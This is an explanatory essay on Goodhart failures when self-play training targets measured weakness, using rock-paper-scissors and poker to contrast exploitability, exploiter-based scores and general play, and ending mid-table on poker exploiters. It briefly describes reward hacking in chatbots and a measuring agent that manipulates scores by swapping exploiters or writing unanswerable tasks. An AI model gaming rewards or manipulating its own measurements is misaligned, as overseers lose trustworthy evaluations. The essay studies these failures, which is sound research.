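# Goodhart failures when self-play training targets measured weakness

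## Self-play, exploitability and Goodhart's law

In self-play, a system learns from games or tasks against copies or past versions of itself, or against partners trained alongside it. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea back more than half a century, to a checkers program in which both sides judged positions with the same function and updated it as they played. TD-Gammon later reached expert level at backgammon by self-play. AlphaGo combined self-play with records of expert human games and beat the world champion at Go, and a refined version dropped the human games. Self-play is attractive because nobody has to supply an opponent and the opposition improves as fast as the learner does.

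The same feature makes it hard to tell whether the learner has improved at anything except playing itself, so trainers look for weaknesses. They build an exploiter, an agent designed only to beat one particular system, or they give the system problems until it fails. The obvious next step is to train away the weaknesses they find. This works well if those weaknesses are a fair sample of all the system's weaknesses. If not, training may remove them and still leave the system as weak as before, or weaker. Distinguishing these outcomes requires a few ideas from game theory, most of which can be explained with rock-paper-scissors.

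### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

In a symmetric zero-sum game, two players have the same options and one player's gain is always the other's loss. A strategy, usually called a "policy" in machine-learning papers, is a complete rule for playing the game. The rule may involve chance, as in "rock half the time, otherwise paper". Let $u(\pi, \sigma)$ be the average payoff of strategy $\pi$ against strategy $\sigma$. In rock-paper-scissors, a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0.

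A best response, in the definition that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, give, is the strategy that earns the most against a fixed opponent:

$$BR(\sigma) = \arg\max_{\pi} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

Against "always rock" it is "always paper". A best response is a specialist, and need not be any good against anybody else.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by switching alone. When both players use the same strategy $\pi^*$, the condition is

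$$u(\pi^*, \pi^*) \geq u(\pi, \pi^*) \quad \text{for every } \pi$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy earns on average at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. That value is the average result when both sides play perfectly. In a symmetric game it is zero, so an equilibrium strategy beats or ties every other strategy on average, though often it only ties. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the only equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random a third of the time, and it only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock.

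Exploitability is how much a strategy loses to its best response, relative to the value of the game $v^*$:

$$e(\pi) = v^* - u(\pi, BR(\pi))$$

"Always rock" has an exploitability of 1, and the equal mixture has 0. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25, because "always paper" wins half of the games against that player and loses a quarter. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) define exploitability as the average of the losses in the two player positions, while Zhang and colleagues, in an early version of their survey, define it as the sum. Figures from two papers can therefore differ by a factor of two for identical agents.

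Exploitability is a worst-case measure, and in some games it can fail to distinguish strong players from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that has one losing line, which a clever opponent could find, with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to their best response, so both are as exploitable as a chess program can be, even though the first is much better at chess. Most people use "good play" to mean something closer to general play, which is the expected result against a stated field of opponents or tasks that took no part in training. Exploitability and general play can diverge, which is one reason the effects of training on weaknesses are so easy to misread.

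### Cycles, and the win rate that does not move

A game is intransitive if its strategies can beat each other in a cycle, as when rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. In a transitive game, every strategy has a rating, and the result of a match depends only on the difference between the two ratings, roughly as the Elo system assumes for chess players. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and noted that few games are purely one or the other.

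Self-play depends on the transitive part of a game. In its simplest form, the learner finds a strategy that beats its current self, adopts it, and repeats. If the game is transitive, a strategy that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, the same procedure takes the learner from "always rock" to "always paper" to "always scissors" and back to "always rock". Each strategy beats the one before it, but exploitability stays at 1 throughout. Hernandez and colleagues saw similar cycles in real learners when they tracked several versions of self-play during training on a simple game.

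*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, reports that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in games such as chess and Go, where both players see everything and take turns, but that in poker, where cards are hidden, it can oscillate and end in strategies that are easy to exploit. The convergence proof is about an ideal learner and does not cover the finite networks that people train in practice. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, a self-play program for board games, and then trained a second program to exploit it.

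The learner's own results will not reveal a cycle. In a symmetric zero-sum game, $u(\pi, \sigma) = -u(\sigma, \pi)$, so $u(\pi, \pi) = 0$ and every strategy breaks even against itself, however strong or weak it is. Leaving ties aside, the win rate is therefore 50% throughout training, even if training has gone wrong. When the opponent is a separate partner learning at the same time, the win rate need not be exactly 50%, but it will still hover around 50% if the two adapt at the same pace.

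*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) reports a case of this in a game where two agents move at the same time on a 10-by-10 grid, painting the tiles they stand on. They can also lock a tile so that the opponent cannot take it back, and whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. After fixing five bugs in a first version, Singh trained the two agents against each other with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) and tested one of them against a randomly moving opponent that was not used in training. The agent won 73.5% of these tests after 8,000 training games, but only 21.6% after 12,000. Two random players split their games evenly, so by then the agent was doing worse than a random player would have. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout.

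Singh attributes the collapse to each agent having specialised against the other's habits and lost the ability to play anyone else. That is plausible, but the paper also describes the end state as a Nash equilibrium between two narrow strategies. This cannot be strictly right, because an equilibrium strategy for this win-or-lose game would not lose on average to random moves. The collapse comes from a single run of one small game, so its size should carry little weight, but it does show that the usual measure can stay steady while play gets much worse.

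In another single run, in which Singh left the agent's inputs unscaled, the agent reached a win rate of 97–100% against its partner but won only 12.6% of its games against the random opponent. To fix this, Singh replaced the partner with the random player in a fifth of the training games. The average win rate against random play across ten runs was then 77.1%. Because the agent had now trained against the random player, that figure is much weaker evidence about general play than the 73.5% and the 21.6%.

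### How trainers measure weakness

Because the self-play win rate is a poor guide, trainers want to measure how badly the system can lose. The cleanest measure is exploitability, which they get by computing an exact best response. They hold the system's strategy fixed, go through the whole tree of possible games, and find the strategy that earns the most against it. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about $10^{14}$ decision points. No-limit hold'em has around $10^{160}$ and Go approximately $10^{170}$, so an exact computation is infeasible for either game.

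For large games, the usual substitute for an exact best response is a trained exploiter. The system is frozen, which turns the game into a single-player problem that the exploiter can learn to solve with standard reinforcement learning. The exploiter's win rate, or its winnings, is then the weakness score. This score is a lower bound, because the true best response does at least as well as any exploiter. A high score therefore proves that a weakness exists, while a low one shows only that this exploiter did not find much.

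How loose the bound is depends on the exploiter. Timbers and colleagues tested two on a simplified two-player hold'em, against crude players whose exact exploitability they could work out by hand. Each exploiter missed about a third of a weakness that the other found almost entirely. Their own exploiter, which combines a learned network with search, recovered 98.9% of the exploitability of a player who acts at random, but only 69% for a player who always calls. Local best response, an older method that looks a short way ahead and relies on a poker rule of thumb, recovered 64.6% for the random player and 99.1% for the one who always calls.

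Matches against a single strong opponent can understate weakness by more than that. In Leduc poker, a tiny version of the game, the same researchers found that a learning agent lost 0.72 points a game to a program close to equilibrium, while a best response would have won about 2.4 points a game from it. The gap arises because a near-equilibrium program plays to limit its own losses rather than to exploit its opponent's mistakes.

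Much of what language models train on has no opponent, so they need a different measure of weakness. The trainer can have a proposer model write tasks, such as mathematics problems, for a solver to attempt, and use the solver's failure rate as the measure. There is no game value to compare this rate with, and a failure may be caused by a badly written task as easily as by a weak solver.

All of these are forms of measured weakness, meaning the loss, failure rate or score gap that a system shows against a particular exploiter, test set or task generator. The number changes with the exploiter, even if the system stays the same.

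### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart first presented *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) in 1975, after a troublesome few years of trying to operate the new approach to money and credit that the British authorities had adopted in 1971. He remarked then that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. An unsigned blog post, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), is written in Goodhart's first person and calls the law a throwaway line. If the text is genuine, he recalled that by 1975 the old relationships between money and incomes had broken down in many countries, for all sorts of reasons, but that the breakdown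 seemed worst for whichever measure of money a country had picked as its target.

In machine learning the measure is often a reward, and the corresponding failure is reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores highly on the reward as written but fails its purpose. A standard example is a chatbot that learns to write longer answers because its graders tended to prefer them, not because longer answers help. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this develops. The reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal during training. Early on, a high proxy score goes with good work. Stronger optimisation then pushes the system towards behaviour that was rare in the data behind the proxy, where high scores no longer indicate good work. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a baseline. In a traffic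 simulation where the goal is short commutes, a system that optimises the proxy is reward hacking if its commutes are longer than those of typical human drivers.

A weakness score is a proxy too, and researchers already train strategies to lower such scores. The methods in *ApproxED* (2023), for example, adjust strategies to reduce an estimate of exploitability computed with learned best responses. Does play improve when the weakness score becomes the training target?

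Training a system to beat an exploiter does not necessarily make it less exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a system always plays rock, and the trainer's exploiter has learned to win every game by playing paper. If the system switched to an equal mixture of the three moves, it would tie with the exploiter on average, and its exploitability would fall from 1 to 0. But training that rewards results against this exploiter favors always playing scissors, which wins every game and leaves exploitability at 1.

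Whether switching to scissors improves general play depends on the opponents. If six in ten play paper and the rest divide evenly between rock and scissors, the system goes from losing an average of 0.4 a game to winning 0.4. If six in ten play rock and the rest divide evenly between paper and scissors, it goes from breaking even to losing 0.4. The weakness score improves by the same amount in both cases.

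## What counts as a Goodhart failure in self-play

The player who switched from rock to scissors learned to beat the trainer's exploiter but stayed exactly as exploitable as before. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the trainer wanted a system that nobody can beat badly or one that does well against the opponents it will actually meet. A weakness score measures neither directly, so describing what happened requires all three quantities.

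### General play, exploitability and measured weakness

Take a policy $\pi$ in a two-player zero-sum game with value $v^*$. Its general play $V$ is its average payoff against the chosen field $F$ of opponents:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim F}\,[u(\pi, \sigma)]$$

Its exploitability $E$, the loss to a best response, is a maximum over all strategies:

$$E(\pi) = \max_{\sigma}\,[v^* - u(\pi, \sigma)]$$

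Measured weakness $M$ is the same maximum taken over a smaller set $D$, which contains only the exploiters that the trainer has:

$$M_D(\pi) = \max_{\sigma \in D}\,[v^* - u(\pi, \sigma)]$$

The largest number in part of a list cannot exceed the largest number in the whole list, so $M \leq E$ for every policy and every choice of $D$. The two are equal exactly when $D$ contains a best response to $\pi$. $E$ is never negative, but $M$ can be. A negative $M$ means that the system beats every exploiter in $D$.

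The choice of $D$ can make a large difference. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) calculated that in no-limit hold'em, with the stacks used in the annual computer competition, a player who always calls loses about 50 big blinds a hand to a best response. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.) They also tested restricted exploiters against this same policy. An exploiter that could only fold or call won nothing, one that could also bet won 34 big blinds a hand, and one that had to wait until the third betting round to bet won 49.

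Despite this, most people use $M$. St-Pierre, Hoock and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Reinforcing a Game AI*, note that people often use the worst result against a set of opponents as a proxy for exploitability. The benchmark in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that number beside each program's average result against the whole population, so it reports $M$ and something close to $V$. On average, the opponent that a program did worst against in the population found 75.2% of the weakness that a separately trained exploiter found. For most programs the share was between 50% and 100%.

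$V$ and $E$ have a link of their own. An average over a field cannot be lower than the worst case, so

$$V(\pi) \geq v^* - E(\pi)$$

Low exploitability therefore puts a floor under general play, whatever the field. Low measured weakness gives no such guarantee against opponents outside $D$.

If training lowers $M$ but the trainer's goal (low $E$ or high $V$) improves by less than $M$ fell, the gain is overstated. If the goal gets worse, that is a reversal. An unchanged goal is the borderline case, and it seems natural to treat it as the extreme case of an overstated gain. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) draws a similar line between a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, and a strong form, in which it does harm. Their distinction is about the effect of further optimisation, which can make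 a system worse even when the training run so far has improved it overall.

Comparing the sizes of two gains also requires a common unit. In a game, $M$, $E$ and $V$ are all payoffs per game. A language model's failure rate on generated problems and its score on some other test have no common unit, so it is easy to recognise a reversal but not the size of an overstatement.

### Measured weakness falls and exploitability does not

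The first way training can go wrong is incomplete detection, in which $D$ contains no best response and training moves the weakness to where no exploiter in $D$ will find it.

Suppose a system plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $(0.5 - t,\ 0.3,\ 0.2 + t)$. Training can change only $t$, which shifts probability from rock to scissors. The trainer has one exploiter, and it always plays paper. The system loses to it whenever it plays rock and beats it whenever it plays scissors, so

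$$M = (0.5 - t) - (0.2 + t) = 0.3 - 2t$$

An opponent who always plays rock would win $(0.2 + t) - 0.3 = t - 0.1$ a game, and one who always plays scissors would win $0.3 - (0.5 - t) = t - 0.2$. The second figure is always smaller than the first, so

$$E = \max(0.3 - 2t,\ t - 0.1)$$

| $t$ | Rock, paper, scissors | $M$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.133 | 0.367, 0.30, 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
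| 0.15 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0, 0.30, 0.70 | −0.70 | 0.40 |

Up to $t = 0.133$, the training works. The paper player is a best response, so $M$ equals $E$, and both fall from 0.30 to 0.033. After that, the best response is to play rock, which the trainer does not test. $M$ keeps falling at the same rate while $E$ rises, and by $t = 0.5$ the system is more exploitable than when training began, even though $M$ has fallen by 1.

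At $t = 0.3$, the classification depends on where the comparison starts. Since the start of training, $M$ has fallen by 0.6 and $E$ by only 0.1, which is an overstated gain. Since $t = 0.133$, $E$ has risen from 0.033 to 0.20, which is a reversal. A trainer who tests only the first and last versions would see some progress but miss that the best version came much earlier.

Adding the other two exploiters removes the reversal. In rock-paper-scissors some single move is always a best response, because the payoff of a mixture is an average of the payoffs of its moves. With all three exploiters in $D$, $M$ therefore equals $E$ for every policy, and training that minimises $M$ stops at $t = 0.133$. Adding the rock player alone would be enough as long as only $t$ can change, but not if training could also change how often the system plays paper. For example, a policy of $(0, 0.6, 0.4)$ beats both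 the paper player and the rock player, giving $M = -0.2$, but loses 0.6 a game to scissors.

Beating one exploiter heavily is dangerous in this game because the system's losses to the three single-move players always add up to zero. For example, if $M$ is −0.70 against the paper player, the other two win 0.70 between them, so $E$ is at least 0.35. Larger games have no such rule, and in the transitive part of a game, learning to beat one opponent also helps against others.

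Each unit of $t$ adds 2 to the payoff against paper and subtracts 1 from each of the payoffs against rock and scissors. If a fraction $q$ of the field's moves are paper, general play, $V$, therefore changes by $3q - 1$ per unit of $t$. It rises throughout training if the field plays paper more than a third of the time and falls throughout if the field plays paper less often, regardless of the turning point in $E$ at $t = 0.133$.

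Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014), in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, produced a gap of this kind on purpose in Leduc poker. Their exploiter was a tree-search program that learned about a policy by sampling its play and grew stronger with more samples. They trained policies to do well against exploiters with a fixed number of samples, then compared them with a near-equilibrium policy whose exploitability was 0.002 bets a game. The trained policies did better than the near-equilibrium one against exploiters with no more samples than those used in training, but they were highly exploitable, and exploiters with far more samples could beat them.

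Davis and colleagues did not regard this as a failure. They argued that being hard to exploit is a strength that exploitability overlooks, and the trained policies lost only a little to the near-equilibrium policy. Their argument is reasonable if the system's opponents will be no better at finding weaknesses than the exploiters in $D$. If the system's makers expect patient attackers who can practise on a copy of it, $E$ is the measure that matters, and a low $M$ is falsely reassuring.

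A held-out exploiter can reveal incomplete detection: if it wins more from the trained system than any exploiter in $D$ does, $M$ is below $E$ for that system. Showing that exploitability rose is harder, because every exploiter gives only a lower bound. If an exploiter wins 0.4 from the new version, the new $E$ is at least 0.4. But even if the best exploiter won only 0.3 from the old version, the old $E$ may still have been 0.5. To establish a reversal, the trainer needs an upper limit on the old exploitability, which usually requires an exact calculation. Without one, the trainer can spend the same effort attacking both versions and treat the result as evidence rather than proof. Only a best response can rule the failure out completely. Held-out exploiters that find nothing new make it less likely, especially if they use different methods from the exploiters in training.

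### Exploitability falls and general play does not

Even with a perfect measurement of $E$, we can't tell whether the system plays better against its field, because $E$ depends on one opponent and $V$ depends on many.

Against a field that always plays rock, the policy $(0.3, 0.5, 0.2)$ wins half its games and loses a fifth, so it earns 0.3 a game. Its worst opponent always plays scissors and wins $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$ a game from it, so its exploitability is 0.2. The equal mixture has an exploitability of 0 and earns 0. A trainer who moves the system from the first policy to the second removes all its exploitability, but also all its winnings against this field. If the goal is general play, the change makes the system worse, even though exploitability was measured correctly.

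If the field always plays paper, the same change is an overstated gain. The first policy loses 0.1 a game to paper, so $V$ improves by 0.1 while $E$ improves by 0.2. If the field always plays scissors, $V$ and $E$ improve by the same amount. In any game, because $V \geq v^* - E$, a system with exploitability $e$ cannot lose more than $e$ on average to any field. If it used to lose more than that to its field, its general play must have improved. But if it was already winning, as it was against the rock players, the inequality does not guarantee that it keeps its winnings.

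In Lisý and Bowling's poker results, a program that folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds a hand on average, while the leading competition programs that they tested were exploitable for several big blinds a hand. Switching any of those programs to folding every hand would have made it much less exploitable, but nobody would call that better poker. "Exploitability fell" is therefore a poor summary of a training run when the new figure is still well above zero, because the worst-case result it guarantees may be lower than what a hopeless player would get.

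The inequality also applies only to two-player zero-sum games. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) gives an example of the problem in the version of Diplomacy without negotiation, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. Copies of an agent could all play moves fixed in advance and unite against any player who deviates. An exploiter seated among them would do badly, so the agent would look hard to exploit without being good at Diplomacy.

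General play is the easiest of the three quantities to test. The trainer plays the old and new versions against the same field and compares their averages. If exploitability fell and the new average is lower by more than chance would explain, that is a reversal. If the average rose by as much as exploitability fell, there is no failure for that field, but there could be for another, so the trainer should name the field before looking at the results. The equal mixture wins less than it could against an opponent who will always play rock, but it may be what a cautious trainer wants if that opponent might start to adapt, and a fall in $E$ is then progress towards the goal itself.

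### The measuring agent has a stake in the score

So far, $D$ has been a fixed set of opponents. In much self-play, another learning agent produces the measurement, and the trainer rewards that agent according to the result. Such a measurement is manipulable, meaning that agent can change $M$ without any change in the system's play.

The policy $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ from earlier loses 0.3 a game to the paper player. If a partner chooses the exploiter and the trainer rewards the partner when the score is low, the partner can replace the paper player with the rock player. The policy beats rock by 0.1 a game, so $M$ drops from 0.3 to −0.1. The apparent gain is entirely false because $E$ stays at 0.3 and $V$ does not change. Further training against the rock player could turn this empty gain into a reversal. It might take the policy to $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, which lowers $M$ to −0.5 but raises $E$ to 0.5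 because the policy has no scissors left to play against paper.

Rewarding the agent for high scores is mostly safer in a game with a sound referee, because an exploiter that earns its reward only by winning can raise $M$ only by finding a real way to win. But the referee's rules may differ from the game that people have in mind. When Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter against their version of AlphaZero at Go, it won by steering the program into finished positions that the computer scored as losses for it. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win. The weakness was real under the rules as coded, but it revealed little about AlphaZero's ability at Go as people play it.

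The danger is greater when a proposer writes tasks for a solver, because the proposer may supply the marking key along with the question. If the key is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure. The relation $M \leq E$ no longer holds, because it assumes that every exploiter plays a legal game and that the scoring is correct. Training the solver to lower this failure rate can teach it to reproduce the errors in the key. If it does so only on the faulty tasks, the gain is empty. If the habit spreads to sound tasks, the solver gets worse as its score improves. (Exploitability is of little use here in any case. Some sound problem will defeat any solver, so the worst-case failure rate is always close to 100%, and the comparison that matters is between $M$ and $V$.)

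To detect manipulation, the trainer can freeze the system and let the measuring agent keep learning. If $M$ falls, the measurement has become more lenient, since the system has not changed. A rise is ambiguous because an honest exploiter also improves with practice, so someone with no stake in the result has to regrade a sample of the games or tasks. If most of the "failures" turn out to be correct answers, the score was wrong, though the error may be accidental. To show that the incentive caused it, the trainer can retrain the measuring agent with a reward that does not depend on the score and see whether the error goes away. If an independent score of the same frozen system agrees with the original, that is good evidence against manipulation, provided that the independent judge does not share the measuring agent's blind spots.

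### Four mechanisms behind the failures

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give the best-known classification of Goodhart failures in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They sort the failures by cause into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants, and note that several often occur together. These variants do not correspond one to one with the three failures above, but they help to explain when a gain is merely overstated and when it reverses.

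Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting the highest scores also selects for favorable errors, so the goal turns out lower than the proxy suggested. A trainer who saves a hundred versions of a system and keeps the one with the lowest $M$ will run into this. In self-play the error is one-sided, since $M$ can miss weaknesses but cannot register false ones when the scoring is sound, so the trainer partly selects for weaknesses that the exploiters overlook. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's earlier post on which the classification rests, calls this the most benign variant and argues that the option with the best proxy score is still the best choice if nothing else is wrong. A second measure with independent errors, such as a held-out exploiter, gives a fair estimate of the true value. If the second score is worse but ranks the versions in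 roughly the same order, noise is a good explanation.

It is debatable whether an overstated gain counts as a Goodhart failure. The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests reserving the term for cases where something goes unexpectedly wrong, which would exclude the ordinary error of an imperfect measure. That restriction has some merit, but in self-play an overstated gain can lead a trainer to release a system that is weaker than it looks, so it is worth counting as a mild failure.

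In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because the change is sharp. The first rock-paper-scissors example is a clean case. Rewriting $E$ in terms of $M$ gives

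$$E = \begin{cases} M & \text{if } M \geq 0.033 \\ 0.05 - M/2 & \text{if } M < 0.033 \end{cases}$$

so an improvement in $M$ lowers $E$ on one side of the boundary and raises it on the other. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime. It would show up in practice as a bend when the trainer plots held-out results against $M$ for successive versions. A straight line up to the latest version rules it out only for the range that training has covered so far.

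Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy by some means other than advancing the goal. Among systems that have never played against a particular exploiter, those that lose little to it may well be the better players. Training one system against that exploiter can reduce its losses to that exploiter without giving it the skill that made the others good. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated results. If the teacher trains test-taking skills, the correlation is likely to weaken.

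*Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes causal Goodhart from the other variants by the fact that it disappears when one only selects for a good proxy value instead of intervening to produce it. A trainer could check whether low $M$ goes with good held-out results, first among systems that never trained against $D$ and then among systems that did. If the relation holds in the first group and fails in the second, the intervention is the cause. Without this comparison, causal Goodhart is easy to confuse with other variants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned reward, expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in its experiments.

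The gap between $E$ and $V$ in the second example fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause. General play depends partly on how much a system wins from opponents' mistakes, which exploitability does not measure. They treat the result as either a worse case of regressional Goodhart or a case of extremal Goodhart, depending on how the missing factor is distributed. The omission can therefore produce either an overstated gain or a reversal.

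Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent whose goals differ from the trainer's, such as the partner who swapped exploiters to keep the score low. The name is misleading in self-play, where many papers call every exploiter an adversary. An exploiter that honestly tries to win opposes the system but does exactly what the trainer wants, so it doesn't meet this condition. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of adversarial Goodhart the cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A proposer does much the same when it writes unanswerable questions because it earns a reward for each failure. *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* adds a related case in which an agent feeds false or selected evidence into another agent's training data, as when a seller posts fake reviews to a rating system.

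## The case for minimising exploitability directly

All the failures described so far require a gap between what the trainer measures and what the trainer wants. In two-player zero-sum games, game theorists can close this gap by taking low exploitability, $E$, as the goal and reducing $E$ itself rather than the losses to a few chosen exploiters. Training then has no proxy to game, provided that it actually lowers $E$.

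The argument for minimising exploitability starts from the difficulty of optimising for general play. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) points out that maximising average winnings requires knowing the distribution of opponents. That distribution may be impractical to find, and it may not even exist. An equilibrium strategy does not depend on it, and its guarantee holds even if the opponent has read the strategy in advance and had years to prepare.

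On this view, minimising exploitability gives up some winnings against weak opponents in return for protection against opponents who change. Rudolph and colleagues add that in complex games, even agents with low but positive exploitability tend to win reliably in practice. This claim is empirical and does not follow from the definition of exploitability.

### Low regret gives low exploitability

The theory also offers a way to minimise exploitability without computing a best response. It relies on regret, which is how much more a player would have earned over a series of games by using the best single strategy throughout. A folk theorem with a proof of only a few lines justifies the method.

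Let $u(x, y)$ be the first player's payoff, so that the second player receives $-u(x, y)$. Over $T$ rounds the players use strategies $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Their average regrets are

$$r_1 = \max_x \frac{1}{T}\sum_t u(x, y_t) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t u(x_t, y_t)$$

$$r_2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t u(x_t, y_t) - \min_y \frac{1}{T}\sum_t u(x_t, y)$$

Adding the two lines cancels the payoffs that the players actually received. Now let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the average strategies. To play an average strategy, a player picks one of the $T$ versions at random before each game and keeps to it until the game ends. Facing $\bar{y}$ therefore earns the same as the average of facing each $y_t$, and the sum becomes

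$$r_1 + r_2 = \max_x u(x, \bar{y}) - \min_y u(\bar{x}, y)$$

The payoff $u(\bar{x}, \bar{y})$ lies between the two terms on the right, so neither player can gain more than $r_1 + r_2$ by changing strategy alone. The pair of averages is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium. Subtracting the value of the game, $v^*$, from both terms shows that the right-hand side is also the exploitability of $\bar{x}$ plus that of $\bar{y}$. If both regrets go to zero, both exploitabilities do too.

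Two copies of a system that cycle in step through rock, paper and scissors tie every game. After three rounds, no fixed choice would have scored above zero, so both regrets are zero and the average strategy plays each move equally often. After the fourth round, each copy has played rock half the time. Always playing paper would have scored 0.25 a game, and the average strategy has an exploitability of 0.25, as the theorem requires. The strategy in use at any moment still has an exploitability of 1.

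The guarantee therefore covers the average of all the versions, not the latest one, which people usually want to release. Using the average requires storing the old versions or training a network to imitate it. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly learns a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies, and again only the average converges. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Rudolph and colleagues call the gold standard for games small enough to store in a table, applies the folk theorem by lowering regret separately at every decision point.

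### Training against a fresh best response

Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, proposed a method that improves the current strategy itself. It computes a best response to that strategy, holds that response fixed, and changes the strategy slightly in the direction that most improves its result against the response. It then computes a new best response and repeats. Both players do this at once.

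The earlier rock-paper-scissors example shows why recomputing the best response matters. Trained only against a paper player, the policy $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ kept moving probability from rock to scissors past $(0.367, 0.3, 0.333)$, where $E$ starts to rise. Exploitability descent starts in the same direction, but it recomputes the best response at that point, where rock wins as much as paper. The updates then alternate between the two opponents. One moves probability from rock to scissors and the next moves it from scissors to paper, so the combined effect is a shift from rock to paper. With small enough steps, the policy ends up close to the equal mixture.

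Lockhart and colleagues proved that the exploitability of each player's strategy converges to zero if the updates use counterfactual values, which are the values of the actions at a decision point, weighted by how likely the opponent and the cards are to lead there. When the method stored the strategy in a table, it converged about as fast as CFR and a form of fictitious play in four benchmark games. A version that used a learned function did better than the table in two of them.

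Computing the best response is the slow step, and the method must repeat it at every update. *ApproxED* replaces this computation with a learned response, for games in which players choose quantities such as amounts of money or time. Training the strategy and the response side by side, which is the obvious approach, can fail even in a very simple game. Suppose one player picks a number $x$ and wants the product $xy$ to be large, while the other picks $y$ and wants it to be small. The only equilibrium is where both numbers are zero. If both players follow their own gradients, they circle around this point for ever, because the second player has to relearn a good reply every time $x$ changes sign.

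One of the paper's two remedies is a neural network that takes the whole strategy as its input and outputs a reply. Training adjusts the network to raise the estimated exploitability and adjusts the strategy to lower it. Because the network can give different replies to different strategies, it can retain an old reply when the strategy changes and use it again later. The update to the strategy also accounts for how the network's reply would change in response.

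The other remedy keeps several candidate replies for each player and updates the strategy against whichever does best. In some games the same candidate always did best, so the others never learned and the method became ordinary side-by-side learning. Training all the candidates, with more weight on the better ones, fixed this. *ApproxED* reports that both methods outperformed earlier ones on a range of continuous games and on training generative adversarial networks.

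Both remedies reopen the gap that the game theorists wanted to close. The estimate is now only a lower bound on $E$, like the measured weakness $M$ in the earlier examples. It can fall because the strategy becomes harder to exploit, or because the strategy shifts to play that the network replies to badly. Continuing to train the network makes the second less likely, but the network is not guaranteed to keep up with changes in the strategy.

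### How far the estimates fall short

In no-limit poker or Go, nobody can compute an exact best response, so the case for minimising exploitability depends on how good the estimates are. One way to estimate exploitability is Lisý and Bowling's local best response. In two-player hold'em, an opponent can hold 1,326 pairs of private cards, and the method starts by treating all those still possible as equally likely. After each of the opponent's actions, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the opponent's strategy would take that action with those cards. It then calculates its chance $w$ of holding the better hand at the end.

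To choose a move, it assumes that nobody will bet again and that the opponent either folds at once or stays in to the end. If the pot holds $P$, calling costs $c$ and the opponent would fold to a bet of $b$ with probability $f$, the estimated value of the bet is

$$f P + (1 - f)\,[\,w'(P + b) - (1 - w')(c + b)\,]$$

where $w'$ is the chance of winning against the hands that would not fold. The method takes the option with the highest value, or folds if none is positive. However crude its assumptions, every move is legal poker, so what it wins is a true lower bound on exploitability.

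Lisý and Bowling ran it against four programs from the annual computer poker competition, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016. These are its winnings in big blinds a hand:

| Options of the exploiter | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1.05 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
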